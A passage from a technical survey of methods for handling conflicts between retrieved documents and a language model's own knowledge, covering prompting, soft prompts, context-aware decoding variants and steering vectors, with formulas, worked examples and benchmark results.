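A third kind of instruction leaves the choice to the model. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested a prompt that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the context but override it in a conflict, and the model answered 73.5 percent of questions correctly when the documents had been tampered with. Such prompts can also make a model reject good documents. In one comparison, the paper's own conflict prompt, CDD, scored higher than ordinary retrieval on altered documents (78.1 percent against 63.0) but lower on clean ones (67.2 percent against 84.9). Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how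 often the retrieved documents are wrong.

### Sensitivity to wording

More forceful wording does not reliably make models follow instructions better. Sun and colleagues tested three instructions of increasing strength: "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over their tasks, Mistral-7B scored 45.7, 46.5 and 49.5 percent. OLMo2-7B scored 45.2, 44.5 and 30.8 percent, losing about a third of its accuracy with the strongest wording. Plausible contradictions greatly reduced Mistral's accuracy at every strength. On the memory task, for example, it scored 55.1 percent under the strong wording when the passage agreed and 23.1 percent when the passage contradicted.

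Some wordings make models refuse to answer. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested an older method that assigns the model a role to change how it settles conflicts between the document and its memory. The method raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.9 to 73.2 percent on the false science passages of FaithEval, but cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.8 to 35.9 percent on MuSiQue because the model often declined to answer. Developers therefore need to retest a prompt whenever they change the model.

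Prompting also lacks a continuous control like the strength of a steering vector, which can be raised slightly. A developer can present the document as the words of a narrator such as Bob, add an instruction, or add more demonstrations, but each is a separate step, and nobody knows in advance how large its effect will be.

### Soft prompts

One way to respond to the problem of wording is to use a soft prompt, which feeds vectors directly into the model's first layer. Training sets the values of these vectors, so they need not correspond to any word.

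Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a soft prompt to tell a model how much to rely on a passage. Their system, CARE, adds a context assessor, a copy of the model with a small set of extra trainable weights. The assessor takes the question, the passage and 16 special tokens as input, and its final hidden states at those tokens become the soft prompt $E$. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, gets its information about the passage from these 16 vectors.

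Training has two stages. First, the assessor learns to compress passages so that the original model can reconstruct them from $E$, using 2 million passages from Wikipedia. Then it learns when a passage deserves trust, using Natural Questions. If the model cannot answer a question from memory, the researchers pair the question with a passage that contains the answer. If the model can, they pair it with a passage on the same topic that lacks the answer. In each case, they define a teacher distribution for the next token $a_i$ of the answer:

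$$P_{\text{teacher}}(a_i) = \begin{cases} P(a_i \mid q, c, a_{<i}) & \text{if the model needs the passage} \\ P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) & \text{if it already knows the answer} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the passage and $a_{<i}$ the answer so far. The training loss adds two terms:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid E, q, a_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid E, q, a_{<i}) \,\|\, P_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

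The first term rewards the correct answer. The second penalises the difference between the model's predictions with the soft prompt and the teacher's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. So when a passage is misleading, the assessor learns to produce vectors that make the model answer as if there were no passage.

CARE raised Mistral-7B's average score across five datasets from 43.6 to 45.8 out of 100, and Llama-3-8B's from 44.0 to 46.7. These modest gains in correctness were measured on ordinary retrieved passages, not deliberately false ones. On WebQuestions, Llama-3-8B scored 46.5 percent with no passage, 37.7 percent with one, and 44.5 percent with a passage and CARE. The soft prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to retrieval, but the model still did better with no passage.

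CARE loses the main advantage of prompting because it needs training, an extra pass through the assessor for each passage, and access to the model's input vectors, which a text-only API does not provide. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) also needs access to the input vectors. It measures how closely the question and the passage match in factual content, then adds this signal to the prompt as vectors beside the trained ones.

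### Drawing out the model's own facts

FaithfulRAG keeps to ordinary text and splits the work into several prompts:

1. The model lists the facts that someone would need in order to answer the question.
2. From that list, it writes a background passage of about 100 words.
3. It breaks this passage into short factual statements.
4. Software cuts the retrieved document into small chunks, compares their meaning with the statements, and keeps the five closest chunks.
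5. The model receives these chunks as "Facts" and the full document as "Context". It reasons from the facts first and turns to the full document if they are not enough.

In one example, the question is what will probably happen to a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact. The document describes an invented planet, Tranus-4, whose gravity grew stronger. The model's own statements about angular momentum lead the software to the chunks on rotation and gravity. The model then gives the document's answer, that gravity will become stronger.

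The method uses the model's statements as search terms. The last prompt contains text from the document but not the statements, so the model never receives the two sources together. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe the method as reconciling the two, but their tests with false passages count only the document's answer as correct.

By that measure it works well. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 67.8 to 79.9 percent on MuSiQue and from 69.5 to 86.3 percent on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Accuracy also rose by 1.3 and 1.4 points with unaltered passages, where there was no conflict. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 78.0 percent on MuSiQue with FaithfulRAG and 78.7 percent with the attributed prompt alone.

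The method requires four model calls per question instead of one, plus the search. Much of the benefit seems to come from the final prompt. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.9 percent with the full method and 80.8 percent without the first call. It scored 59.8 percent when given the selected chunks with a plain question in place of the final prompt, and 64.8 percent when only asked to reason step by step. Both scores were below the 67.0 percent it reached with just the document.

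*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) uses the model's memory more directly. It prompts the model for its own answer, then for alternatives to that answer, and separately for a summary based only on the retrieved text. This allows the answers from memory to be compared with the document, but it requires even more model calls.

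## Context-aware decoding and its variants

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) in *Trusting Your Evidence*, and most later decoding methods build on it. For each token of the answer, CAD runs the model once with the document and once without it, then raises the scores of tokens that the document made more probable.

### How CAD scores a token

Let $p_{\text{with}}(t)$ be the probability of token $t$ when the prompt contains the document, and $p_{\text{without}}(t)$ its probability when the prompt contains only the question. Both runs also include the part of the answer generated so far. The second run shows which answer the model favours from memory, so the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the document raises or lowers the token's chances. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power $\alpha$:

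$$\tilde p(t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{with}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(t)}{p_{\text{without}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{p_{\text{with}}(t)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{without}}(t)^{\alpha}}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In practice it works with the logits $z$ from the two runs, which gives the same distribution:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

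Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding with the document in the prompt. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose that the passage names Lyon as the capital of France. With the passage, the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.45 and Paris 0.55, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces Paris. Without the passage, it gives Lyon 0.01, Paris 0.95, and the remaining 0.04 to a word that the passage rules out. At $\alpha = 1$ the scores are

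$$\text{Lyon: } \frac{0.45^2}{0.01} = 20.25 \qquad\qquad \text{Paris: } \frac{0.55^2}{0.95} \approx 0.32$$

After rescaling, Lyon has a probability of about 98 percent. The passage had made Lyon 45 times as probable and cut the probability of Paris to a little more than half its earlier value. CAD amplifies these changes, so Lyon becomes the more probable answer even though Paris was still ahead with the passage alone.

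### Early results and the cost of a second run

CAD produced large gains in its first tests. On NQ-Swap, the set of Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, LLaMA-30B gave the document answer to 9.6 percent of questions with greedy decoding and 37.7 percent with CAD. On MemoTrap, where a model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word (such as "early" after "Better late than"), its score rose from 25.8 to 50.6 percent. On the unaltered Natural Questions, its score rose from 23.8 to 34.0 percent.

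The models tested were mostly base models from 2021 to 2023, which had no training in following instructions and often made poor use of any document. FLAN-T5 was the only instruction-tuned family in the test. Without CAD, its two versions already gave the document's answer to 71.4 and 73.0 percent of the NQ-Swap questions, and CAD added only 1.9 and 4.1 points. On the unaltered questions, CAD lowered their scores by 1.5 and 3.0 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5 having seen Natural Questions in training.

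In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) repeated the summarisation experiments with eight models. An automatic classifier of factual faithfulness rated the CAD summaries of news articles higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. On medical questions, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 raised the average faithfulness score from 89.1 to 93.3 but lowered the overlap with human-written answers from 24.0 to 23.1.

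Part of the gain on news may come from the baseline, because both studies generated summaries by sampling, which picks tokens partly at random. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that greedy decoding did better than sampling on one of the two news sets. On that set, Llama3-70B with greedy decoding scored 91.4 for factual consistency without CAD and 91.0 with it.

The second run takes less computation than the first because it leaves out the document. For a document of $|c|$ tokens, a question of $|x|$ and an answer of $|y|$, Xu estimates the total work as proportional to $|c| + 2|x| + 2|y|$, compared with $|c| + |x| + |y|$ for ordinary decoding. With a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and a 10-token answer, that is about 3 percent more. CAD slows generation by much more than that, because every new token needs two passes through the model. On one graphics card, Xu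 measured 0.077 seconds per token with CAD and 0.042 without. Running the two passes in parallel would save time but take more memory.

CAD also needs the model's scores over the whole vocabulary, which rules out any commercial model that returns only text.

### The cost when document and memory agree

In principle, CAD does nothing when the document adds no information, because each word's probability is then the same with and without the document, so their ratio is 1. But real documents change the probabilities of many words, even when they support the answer the model already had.

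CAD can pick a wrong answer even when the model strongly favours the right one both with and without the passage. Suppose a passage correctly names Paris and also mentions the Seine. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 with the passage and 0.95 without it, and gives "Seine" 0.02 with the passage and 0.0001 without it. At $\alpha = 1$, Paris scores $0.97^2/0.95 \approx 0.99$ and Seine scores $0.02^2/0.0001 = 4$, so CAD picks Seine. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B an article on the CN Tower and asked how many steps the tower has. With CAD, the model replied with a sentence about a police officer's record climb.

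The NQ-Synth dataset measures how much CAD lowers accuracy when the passage and the model's memory agree. To build it, the researchers asked Llama3-70B 500 questions and wrote the model's answers into the passages. They then asked the questions again with the passages supplied. Greedy decoding matched the passage in 88.2 percent of cases, and CAD in 64.0 percent. On NQ-Swap, where passage and memory disagree, CAD raised the score from 51.6 to 79.6 percent.

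They also compared how each method reordered the 20 most probable tokens. For CAD, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.56 on conflicting passages and 0.57 on agreeing ones, so CAD changes the ranking about as much when there is no conflict to correct.

A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the damage but does not remove it. When Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each of five ordinary question sets, CAD with Llama3-8B averaged 59.2 percent. Greedy decoding averaged 62.9 percent and scored higher on every set.

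### Setting the contrast token by token

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a number computed afresh for each token. This number is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far each lies from their average $m$:

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{with}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{without}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{with}} + p_{\text{without}})$$

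KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, $\alpha_t$ is 0 when the two runs agree completely and 1 when they share no tokens. In the Lyon example, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.25, which gives Lyon a probability of 71 percent. In long texts, the first tokens tend to be generic and the divergence is low, so for those tasks the program sets $\alpha_t$ to at least 0.3.

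AdaCAD removed most of the accuracy loss that CAD causes when the document and the model's memory agree. With AdaCAD, Llama3-70B scored 86.4 percent on NQ-Synth, close to the 88.2 percent of greedy decoding, but its 62.8 percent on NQ-Swap was well short of CAD's 79.6. Across four models, AdaCAD gained 10 to 15 points over greedy decoding on NQ-Swap, while its average on the five ordinary datasets stayed within 0.7 points of greedy decoding. It is safer than CAD but brings little benefit where documents are accurate.

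*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, a method that tries to find the individual tokens that are in conflict. It assumes that the information content of a token in natural text is usually close to the entropy of the model's distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and so how uncertain the model is. The method compares a token's information content when the document is supplied, $-\log p_{\text{with}}(t)$, with the entropy when it is not, $H_{\text{without}}$. A softmax turns these differences into a distribution, and the method flags tokens at its two extremes.

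In the formula, $H_{\text{without}}$ is the same number for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a quantity proportional to $1/p_{\text{with}}(t)$. The test therefore does not use the memory run, and mainly detects whether the model is undecided after reading the document. With the published settings, the method flags the leading tokens when at least two of them have more than a quarter of the top token's probability with the document. It also flags a few of the least probable tokens.

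Flagged tokens get the CAD score with $\alpha = 1$, and the others keep their ordinary probability. In the Lyon example, the probabilities 0.45 and 0.55 are close enough for COIECD to flag both cities, so it chooses Lyon, as CAD does. If the model gave Lyon 0.10 and Paris 0.90 with the passage, CAD would still choose Lyon, with a probability of about 54 percent, but COIECD would keep Paris.

The gains are small. Yuan and colleagues split the unaltered Natural Questions by whether Llama2-13B's memory agreed with the passage. When the two disagreed, the score rose from 38.5 percent with greedy decoding to 39.9 with COIECD and 40.5 with CAD. When they agreed, the score fell from 73.1 percent with greedy decoding to 72.4 with COIECD and 67.5 with CAD. On the conflicting questions, when a search system supplied a single, often irrelevant passage, greedy decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8 percent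 and CAD scored 16.2.

### CoCoA and a formula that does not match its results

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, report much larger gains. Their method blends the two distributions with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$q(t) \propto p_{\text{without}}(t)^{1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{with}}(t)^{\lambda}$$

Three signals set the weight at every token. $D$ is the Rényi divergence, another measure of how much the distributions differ, which they tune to be sensitive to improbable tokens. $\Delta H$ is the drop in entropy when the document is added. The margin $m$ is the gap between the two most probable tokens with the document. With the published settings, their two equations reduce to

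$$\lambda = \sigma\big(5 \log m - D - \Delta H\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Khandelwal and colleagues write that strong conflict pushes $\lambda$ toward 1, and so toward the document. But $D$ has a minus sign in the printed formula, so strong conflict pushes $\lambda$ toward 0 instead. In the Lyon example, $\lambda$ is practically zero and the answer is Paris. The blend also cannot favour the document more than ordinary decoding does, because ordinary decoding is the case $\lambda = 1$.

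Yet Llama3-70B's reported score on NQ-Swap rises from 55.7 percent with greedy decoding to 88.3 percent with CoCoA. The same problem appears in an experiment that removes one component and fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5. Memory should then count for more than in ordinary decoding, but Llama3-8B's reported score for following the altered passages rises from 47.8 to 62.5 percent.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* offers an explanation based on the public code. The code fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5 and adds a contrast term absent from the formula, which makes it equivalent to CAD with $\alpha = 0.5$. In the paper's tests, the two gave identical scores in every condition on Llama2-13B but differed widely on Mistral-7B, so the explanation may be incomplete. Either way, the published gains are weak evidence for the three signals.

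### CK-PLUG, which can also favour memory

The methods so far aim to make the document count for more. CK-PLUG, the method of *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), has a dial that runs in both directions. It first checks whether the document made the model less certain of the next token, that is, whether entropy rose. If not, the program decodes as usual. If so, it scores the leading tokens by

$$\kappa \log p_{\text{without}}(t) + (1-\kappa) \log \frac{p_{\text{with}}(t)}{p_{\text{without}}(t)}$$

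At $\kappa = 1$ the score depends only on memory, and at $\kappa = 0$ it depends only on the change due to the document. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the memory terms cancel, leaving half of $\log p_{\text{with}}(t)$, which ranks the tokens exactly as ordinary decoding does.

On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama3-8B normally had a memorisation ratio of 43.5 percent. Setting $\kappa = 0$ lowered it to 9.9 percent, and setting $\kappa = 1$ raised it to 71.9 percent. The share of replies with the document answer, normally 43.9 percent, rose to 63.5 percent at $\kappa = 0$ and fell to 22.5 percent at $\kappa = 1$.

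Without the entropy check, the model more often gives neither the document answer nor the memory answer. With the check and $\kappa = 0$, 82.4 percent of Llama3-8B's replies contained one or the other, close to the 83.7 percent under ordinary decoding. When the researchers applied the formula to every token, the figure dropped to 53.8 percent. But the check also makes the method less useful against false documents. If a persuasive passage raises the model's confidence in Lyon, entropy falls and CK-PLUG doesn't intervene, even at $\kappa = 1$.

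An automatic mode sets $\kappa$ to the entropy with the document divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. The method acts only where the document raised entropy, so this $\kappa$ always exceeds 0.5 and the adjustment always goes toward memory. The automatic mode therefore protects against confusing documents but cannot increase faithfulness to the document. On six ordinary retrieval tasks with four models, it improved on plain retrieval in 20 of 24 comparisons, mostly by less than two points.

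### One family of mixtures

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* shows that CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA all use the same formula with different weights:

$$q_w(t) \propto p_{\text{without}}(t)^{1-w}\; p_{\text{with}}(t)^{w}$$

At $w = 0$ the model answers from memory alone, and at $w = 1$ it decodes as usual with the document. Between these values the formula blends the two distributions. Above 1 the exponent on memory becomes negative, so the formula penalises tokens for being probable without the document. CK-PLUG also fits this formula, since under greedy decoding it picks the same token as a mixture with $w = (1-\kappa)/\kappa$. The table applies each method to the example in which Paris leads Lyon by 0.55 to 0.45.

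| Method | Weight $w$ | Probability of Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 45% |
| CAD | $1 + \alpha$, here 2 | 98% |
| AdaCAD | 1 to 2, here 1.25 | 71% |
| COIECD | 2 for flagged tokens, 1 for others | 98% |
| CoCoA, printed formula | 0 to 1, here about 0 | 1% |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 88% |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | below 1 where it acts, here 0.32 | 9% |

These methods solve different optimisation problems depending on the weight. A weight between 0 and 1 gives the distribution closest to memory among all those within a set distance of the with-document distribution, and this result always lies between the two sources. A weight above 1 gives the distribution that best combines closeness to the with-document distribution with distance from memory, and this result can move arbitrarily far past the with-document distribution.

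To see which answer wins, compare two tokens $a$ and $b$. Let $\ell_{\text{with}}$ be the logarithm of $p_{\text{with}}(a)/p_{\text{with}}(b)$, and define $\ell_{\text{without}}$ in the same way. Taking logarithms of the mixture gives a straight line in $w$:

$$\ell(w) = (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{without}} + w\,\ell_{\text{with}}, \qquad w^{*} = \frac{\ell_{\text{without}}}{\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}}$$

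The preferred token changes at $w^{*}$, where the line crosses zero. For Lyon against Paris, $\ell_{\text{without}} = \ln(0.01/0.95) \approx -4.55$ and $\ell_{\text{with}} = \ln(0.45/0.55) \approx -0.20$. This puts $w^{*}$ at about 1.05, just above the ordinary decoding value of 1, so even a very weak contrast produces Lyon.

Suppose the passage is more persuasive, and the model gives Lyon 0.80 and Paris 0.20 after reading it. The answer then flips to Lyon at $w \approx 0.77$, so ordinary decoding ($w = 1$) already produces Lyon. Raising $w$ to 2 only lifts Lyon's probability from 80 to more than 99.9 percent. Because the line crosses zero only once, no weight above 1 can make Paris the more likely answer. These methods therefore reinforce a false document's answer once the model already favors it.

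By the same algebra, CAD can improve the outcome only if the memory answer, or some third word, is still the most probable after the model has read the document, and the document has shifted the odds far enough toward the document answer. The paper argues that weights above 1 are needed when memory is wrong and the document is right. By its own formula, they are needed only when the model reads the correct document and still prefers the wrong answer.

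### Tests with true and false documents

TriState-Bench draws on 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and uses 400 examples for each of three situations. In "correction", the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. In "resistance", the memory is right and the passage is wrong, and in "agreement" both are right. The target is always the factually correct answer, whereas in NQ-Swap a model scores by repeating the answer in the altered passage.

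The following results are for the base version of Llama3-8B. Each figure is the percentage of replies that exactly match the correct answer.

| Weight $w$ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory only) | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 71.0 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 |
| 0.75 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| 1.25 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 41.5 |
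| 1.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| 2 (CAD, $\alpha = 1$) | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 0.75, accuracy on correction rises and accuracy on resistance falls sharply, because more questions pass their flip point. No single weight does well on both. On the test question about the capital of France, all four base models in the study answered Paris from memory, but Lyon when given a false passage under ordinary decoding. CAD and its variants also gave Lyon, so contrast added nothing even for someone who wanted the model to follow the passage.

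The results in the correction column are more surprising, since CAD seems best suited to this situation. It lowered accuracy there in every model, from 91.3 percent with ordinary decoding to 70.5 percent in Mistral-7B, from 89.5 to 25.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 86.5 to 66.0 in Llama2-13B.

CAD also did badly on ordinary question answering. Llama3-8B answered 31.61 percent of Natural Questions items correctly with greedy decoding and 14.76 percent with CAD. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60.35 to 21.85 percent. The size of the loss depends on the set-up. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell only from 44.6 to 36.0 percent.

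Many of these failures are not choices of the wrong fact. At high weights the text itself goes wrong, in a different way for each model:

- Llama3-8B keeps writing. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answers "Sudan" at $w = 0.75$, but at $w = 2$ it copies a whole sentence from the passage.
- Qwen2.5-7B stops too soon, so that "Greenland shark" becomes "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" becomes "Alexander".
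- Mistral-7B breaks down into rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

The straight-line formula covers the first two failures if $a$ is a token that continues the answer and $b$ is the one that ends it. If the document slightly raises the odds of continuing over stopping, a high weight raises them a lot, and the same goes for stopping. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* attributes Qwen's short answers to a strong tendency to stop in its memory. That can't be right as stated, because the negative exponent on memory's probabilities lowers the scores of tokens that memory makes likely. Under the formula, a higher weight shortens answers only if the document itself makes stopping relatively more likely. Mistral's failure resembles the Seine example. A token that is almost impossible without the document has a tiny denominator, so a small rise in its probability can give it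 the highest score.

Exact matching makes the first two failures look worse than they are, since it counts a correct name inside a long sentence as an error. On a measure that gives credit for shared words, Llama3-8B's correction score drops from 70.8 with ordinary decoding to 41.1 with CAD, which is still a large loss but smaller than under exact matching.

### Adaptive Regime Routing

The paper's own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), chooses at each token whether to move toward the document or toward memory. It compares the highest probability in each run. If the run with the document is more confident, the weight goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $s$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, determines how far:

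$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if } \max p_{\text{with}} > \max p_{\text{without}} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first Lyon example, the model's top probability is 0.55 with the passage and 0.95 without it, so ARR sets $w$ to about 0.75 and Lyon falls to 21 percent. With the more persuasive passage, the top probabilities are 0.80 and 0.95, the divergence is larger, and $w$ drops to about 0.42. This is below the flip point of 0.77, so the answer changes from Lyon back to Paris.

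| Base model | Resistance, greedy → ARR | Correction, greedy → ARR | Natural Questions, greedy → ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5 → 33.3 | 59.5 → 75.0 | 31.6 → 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 22.5 | 91.3 → 88.0 | 39.3 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 15.8 | 89.5 → 85.8 | 60.4 → 48.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.8 → 17.0 | 86.5 → 84.3 | 46.5 → 43.4 |

ARR raises the four models' resistance to false documents from under 6 percent to between 16 and 33 percent, a much larger gain than any other adaptive method achieves. Three of the four models lose a few points on correction and more on some ordinary questions; Qwen2.5-7B loses 12 points on Natural Questions. The paper's claim that resistance improves without a loss on correction is true only for Llama3-8B.

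Instruction-tuned models show a similar trade-off. The chat version of Llama2-13B gained 10.5 points on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction, and its overall score fell from 50.2 to 44.2 percent. The instruction-tuned Llama3-8B improved overall, from 61.0 to 66.8 percent, but dropped from 31.1 to 25.0 on Natural Questions.

ARR's weak point is that it treats the more confident source as the better one, and a model can be highly confident in a fact that has since changed. For example, if a model's weights encode an outdated football champion, ARR would often discount an accurate report of the latest final.

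### Where contrast is worth using

The benefit of CAD depends on how often the model still answers from memory when given the document. The original experiments are consistent with this. LLaMA-30B, which almost never followed the altered passages, gained 28 points, while FLAN-T5, which already followed them more than 70 percent of the time, gained 2 to 4.

The share of questions whose passages conflict with the model's memory matters just as much. For Llama3-70B, CAD gained 28.0 points on conflicting passages and lost 24.2 on agreeing ones, so it improves the total only if conflicts make up more than about 46 percent of the questions. AdaCAD gained 11.2 points and lost 1.8, so it breaks even at about 14 percent. Both thresholds count repeating an altered passage as a success, so a system that retrieves some false documents would need a stricter test.

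CAD has less to correct in instruction-tuned models. With ordinary decoding, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B gave the right answer in 92.5 percent of the TriState-Bench correction cases, and CAD lowered this to 60.8 percent. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata, there was almost nothing to correct in GPT-5.5's answers. The remaining room for improvement is in open models on harder material, such as ConFiQA's multi-step questions.

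## Adding a steering vector for or against the document

Like context-aware decoding, steering compares the model with and without a document, but it compares hidden states and does so in advance. Researchers record how a document changes the hidden states on a set of example questions and store the average change as a fixed vector. They then add this vector to the hidden states when the model answers new questions, so each token takes one run of the model instead of the two that context-aware decoding needs.

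### The difference-of-means recipe

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that ask the same question. One prompt in each pair should lead the model to answer from the document, and the other to answer from memory.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the hidden state of the last token at each layer. By that point the model has read the whole prompt.
3. In each pair, subtract the memory prompt's hidden state from the document prompt's, then average the differences over all pairs.
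4. Choose a layer.
5. When the model answers a new question, add the vector at that layer, multiplied by a steering strength.

For $n$ pairs, layer $l$ and strength $m$, this gives

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x^{(l)}_{i,\text{doc}} - x^{(l)}_{i,\text{mem}}\big), \qquad x^{(l)} \leftarrow x^{(l)} + m\,v^{(l)}$$

The difference within a single pair also reflects the question's subject, such as France or football. Averaging the differences largely cancels these subject-specific parts and keeps what the pairs have in common. If hidden states had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) with the document and (1, 2) without it, the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it at strength 2 would change a new hidden state of (1, 2) to (5, 0).

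The standard recipe in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) averages the hidden states over the tokens of written answers instead of using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

### ContextFocus

Anand and colleagues built their vector, ContextFocus, from 1,501 NQ-Swap examples. Each document prompt contained an instruction to answer from the passage, the passage itself and the question, while the memory prompt contained only the question. In one passage, the figure skater Mirai Nagasu plays Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, a role that was in fact Rob Reiner's. The researchers wrote the instruction in 20 ways and drew one at random for each example, so that the vector would not depend on a single phrasing.

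To choose the layer, they tried each one at strength 2 on 200 held-out questions and kept the one that produced the most document answers. This was layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. All three are in the first half of the network. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate in the second half, so the vector can still influence how later layers build the answer. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which steered several models with vectors for refusal and for conflict, found the strongest effects in middle-to-late layers. Steering at the very last layers sometimes badly reduced accuracy.

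The program adds the vector to every token after the prompt, according to the published formula. Taken literally, this would leave the first word of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts that word from the last prompt token. But in the Starbucks example the first word changes from "Kevin" to "Brian", so the program probably starts adding the vector slightly earlier.

On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, steering raised the share of answers that followed the document from 35.3 to 70.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 47.3 to 65.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. It also removed useful corrections. Given a passage that calls the basketball player Kyle Korver a center, the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model replied that he is "actually a skilled shooting guard, not a center". The steered model wrote only "Kyle Korver is a skilled center." Steering shortened the model's average reply from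 31 tokens to 16.

#### Which part of the prompt matters

There are also separate vectors for the passage and the instruction. Let $h(s,c,q)$ be the last-token hidden state for a prompt with instruction $s$, passage $c$ and question $q$. The results are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap.

| Vector | Formula | Document answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.5 | 22.8 |
| Passage only | $h(c,q) - h(q)$ | 67.0 | 11.4 |
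| Instruction only | $h(s,c,q) - h(c,q)$ | 64.0 | 18.1 |
| Both | $h(s,c,q) - h(q)$ | 75.4 | 8.0 |

The combined vector is exactly the sum of the passage vector and the instruction vector, since $h(c,q)$ cancels, and its gain of 19.9 points is close to the sum of their gains, 11.5 and 8.5. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly is critical, but the two effects may simply add. If all three vectors had the same strength setting, some of the combined vector's advantage may also come from its being longer. A test with vectors of equal length would show whether it does.

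A vector built from multiple-choice prompts did less well, giving the document's answer 69.5 percent of the time. In those prompts, one option began "According to the context" and the other "Notwithstanding the context". The two prompts in a pair differed only in the final letter, which committed the model to one option.

#### How strong to make it

The next table shows how steering strength affects Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the share of replies in which the same one, two or three tokens often recur immediately.

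| Strength | Document answers | Memory answers | Repetitive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

Anand and colleagues label these results as NQ-Swap, but they mention 1,000 ConFiQA questions when describing the repetition test. The unsteered rate of 36.1 percent is also closer to the 35.3 percent they report elsewhere for ConFiQA than to the 55.5 percent they report for NQ-Swap.

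Between strengths 2 and 3, document answers fall by 13.5 points, although only 4 percent of replies are repetitive. Memory answers do not return, so the extra failures match neither the document nor the model's memory. Some are answers that stop too soon, such as "Brian Nic" for the chief executive of Starbucks at strength 3.

In another example, the passage describes the first Harry Potter book, but the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, the model answers at length from memory. At strength 2, it answers that there is no prophecy in the provided text, which is what an operator would want if answers had to come only from the documents. But at strength 3, it answers that there is a prophecy, about a boy born from his "mother's mother's mother's mother's", and keeps repeating the word without stopping.

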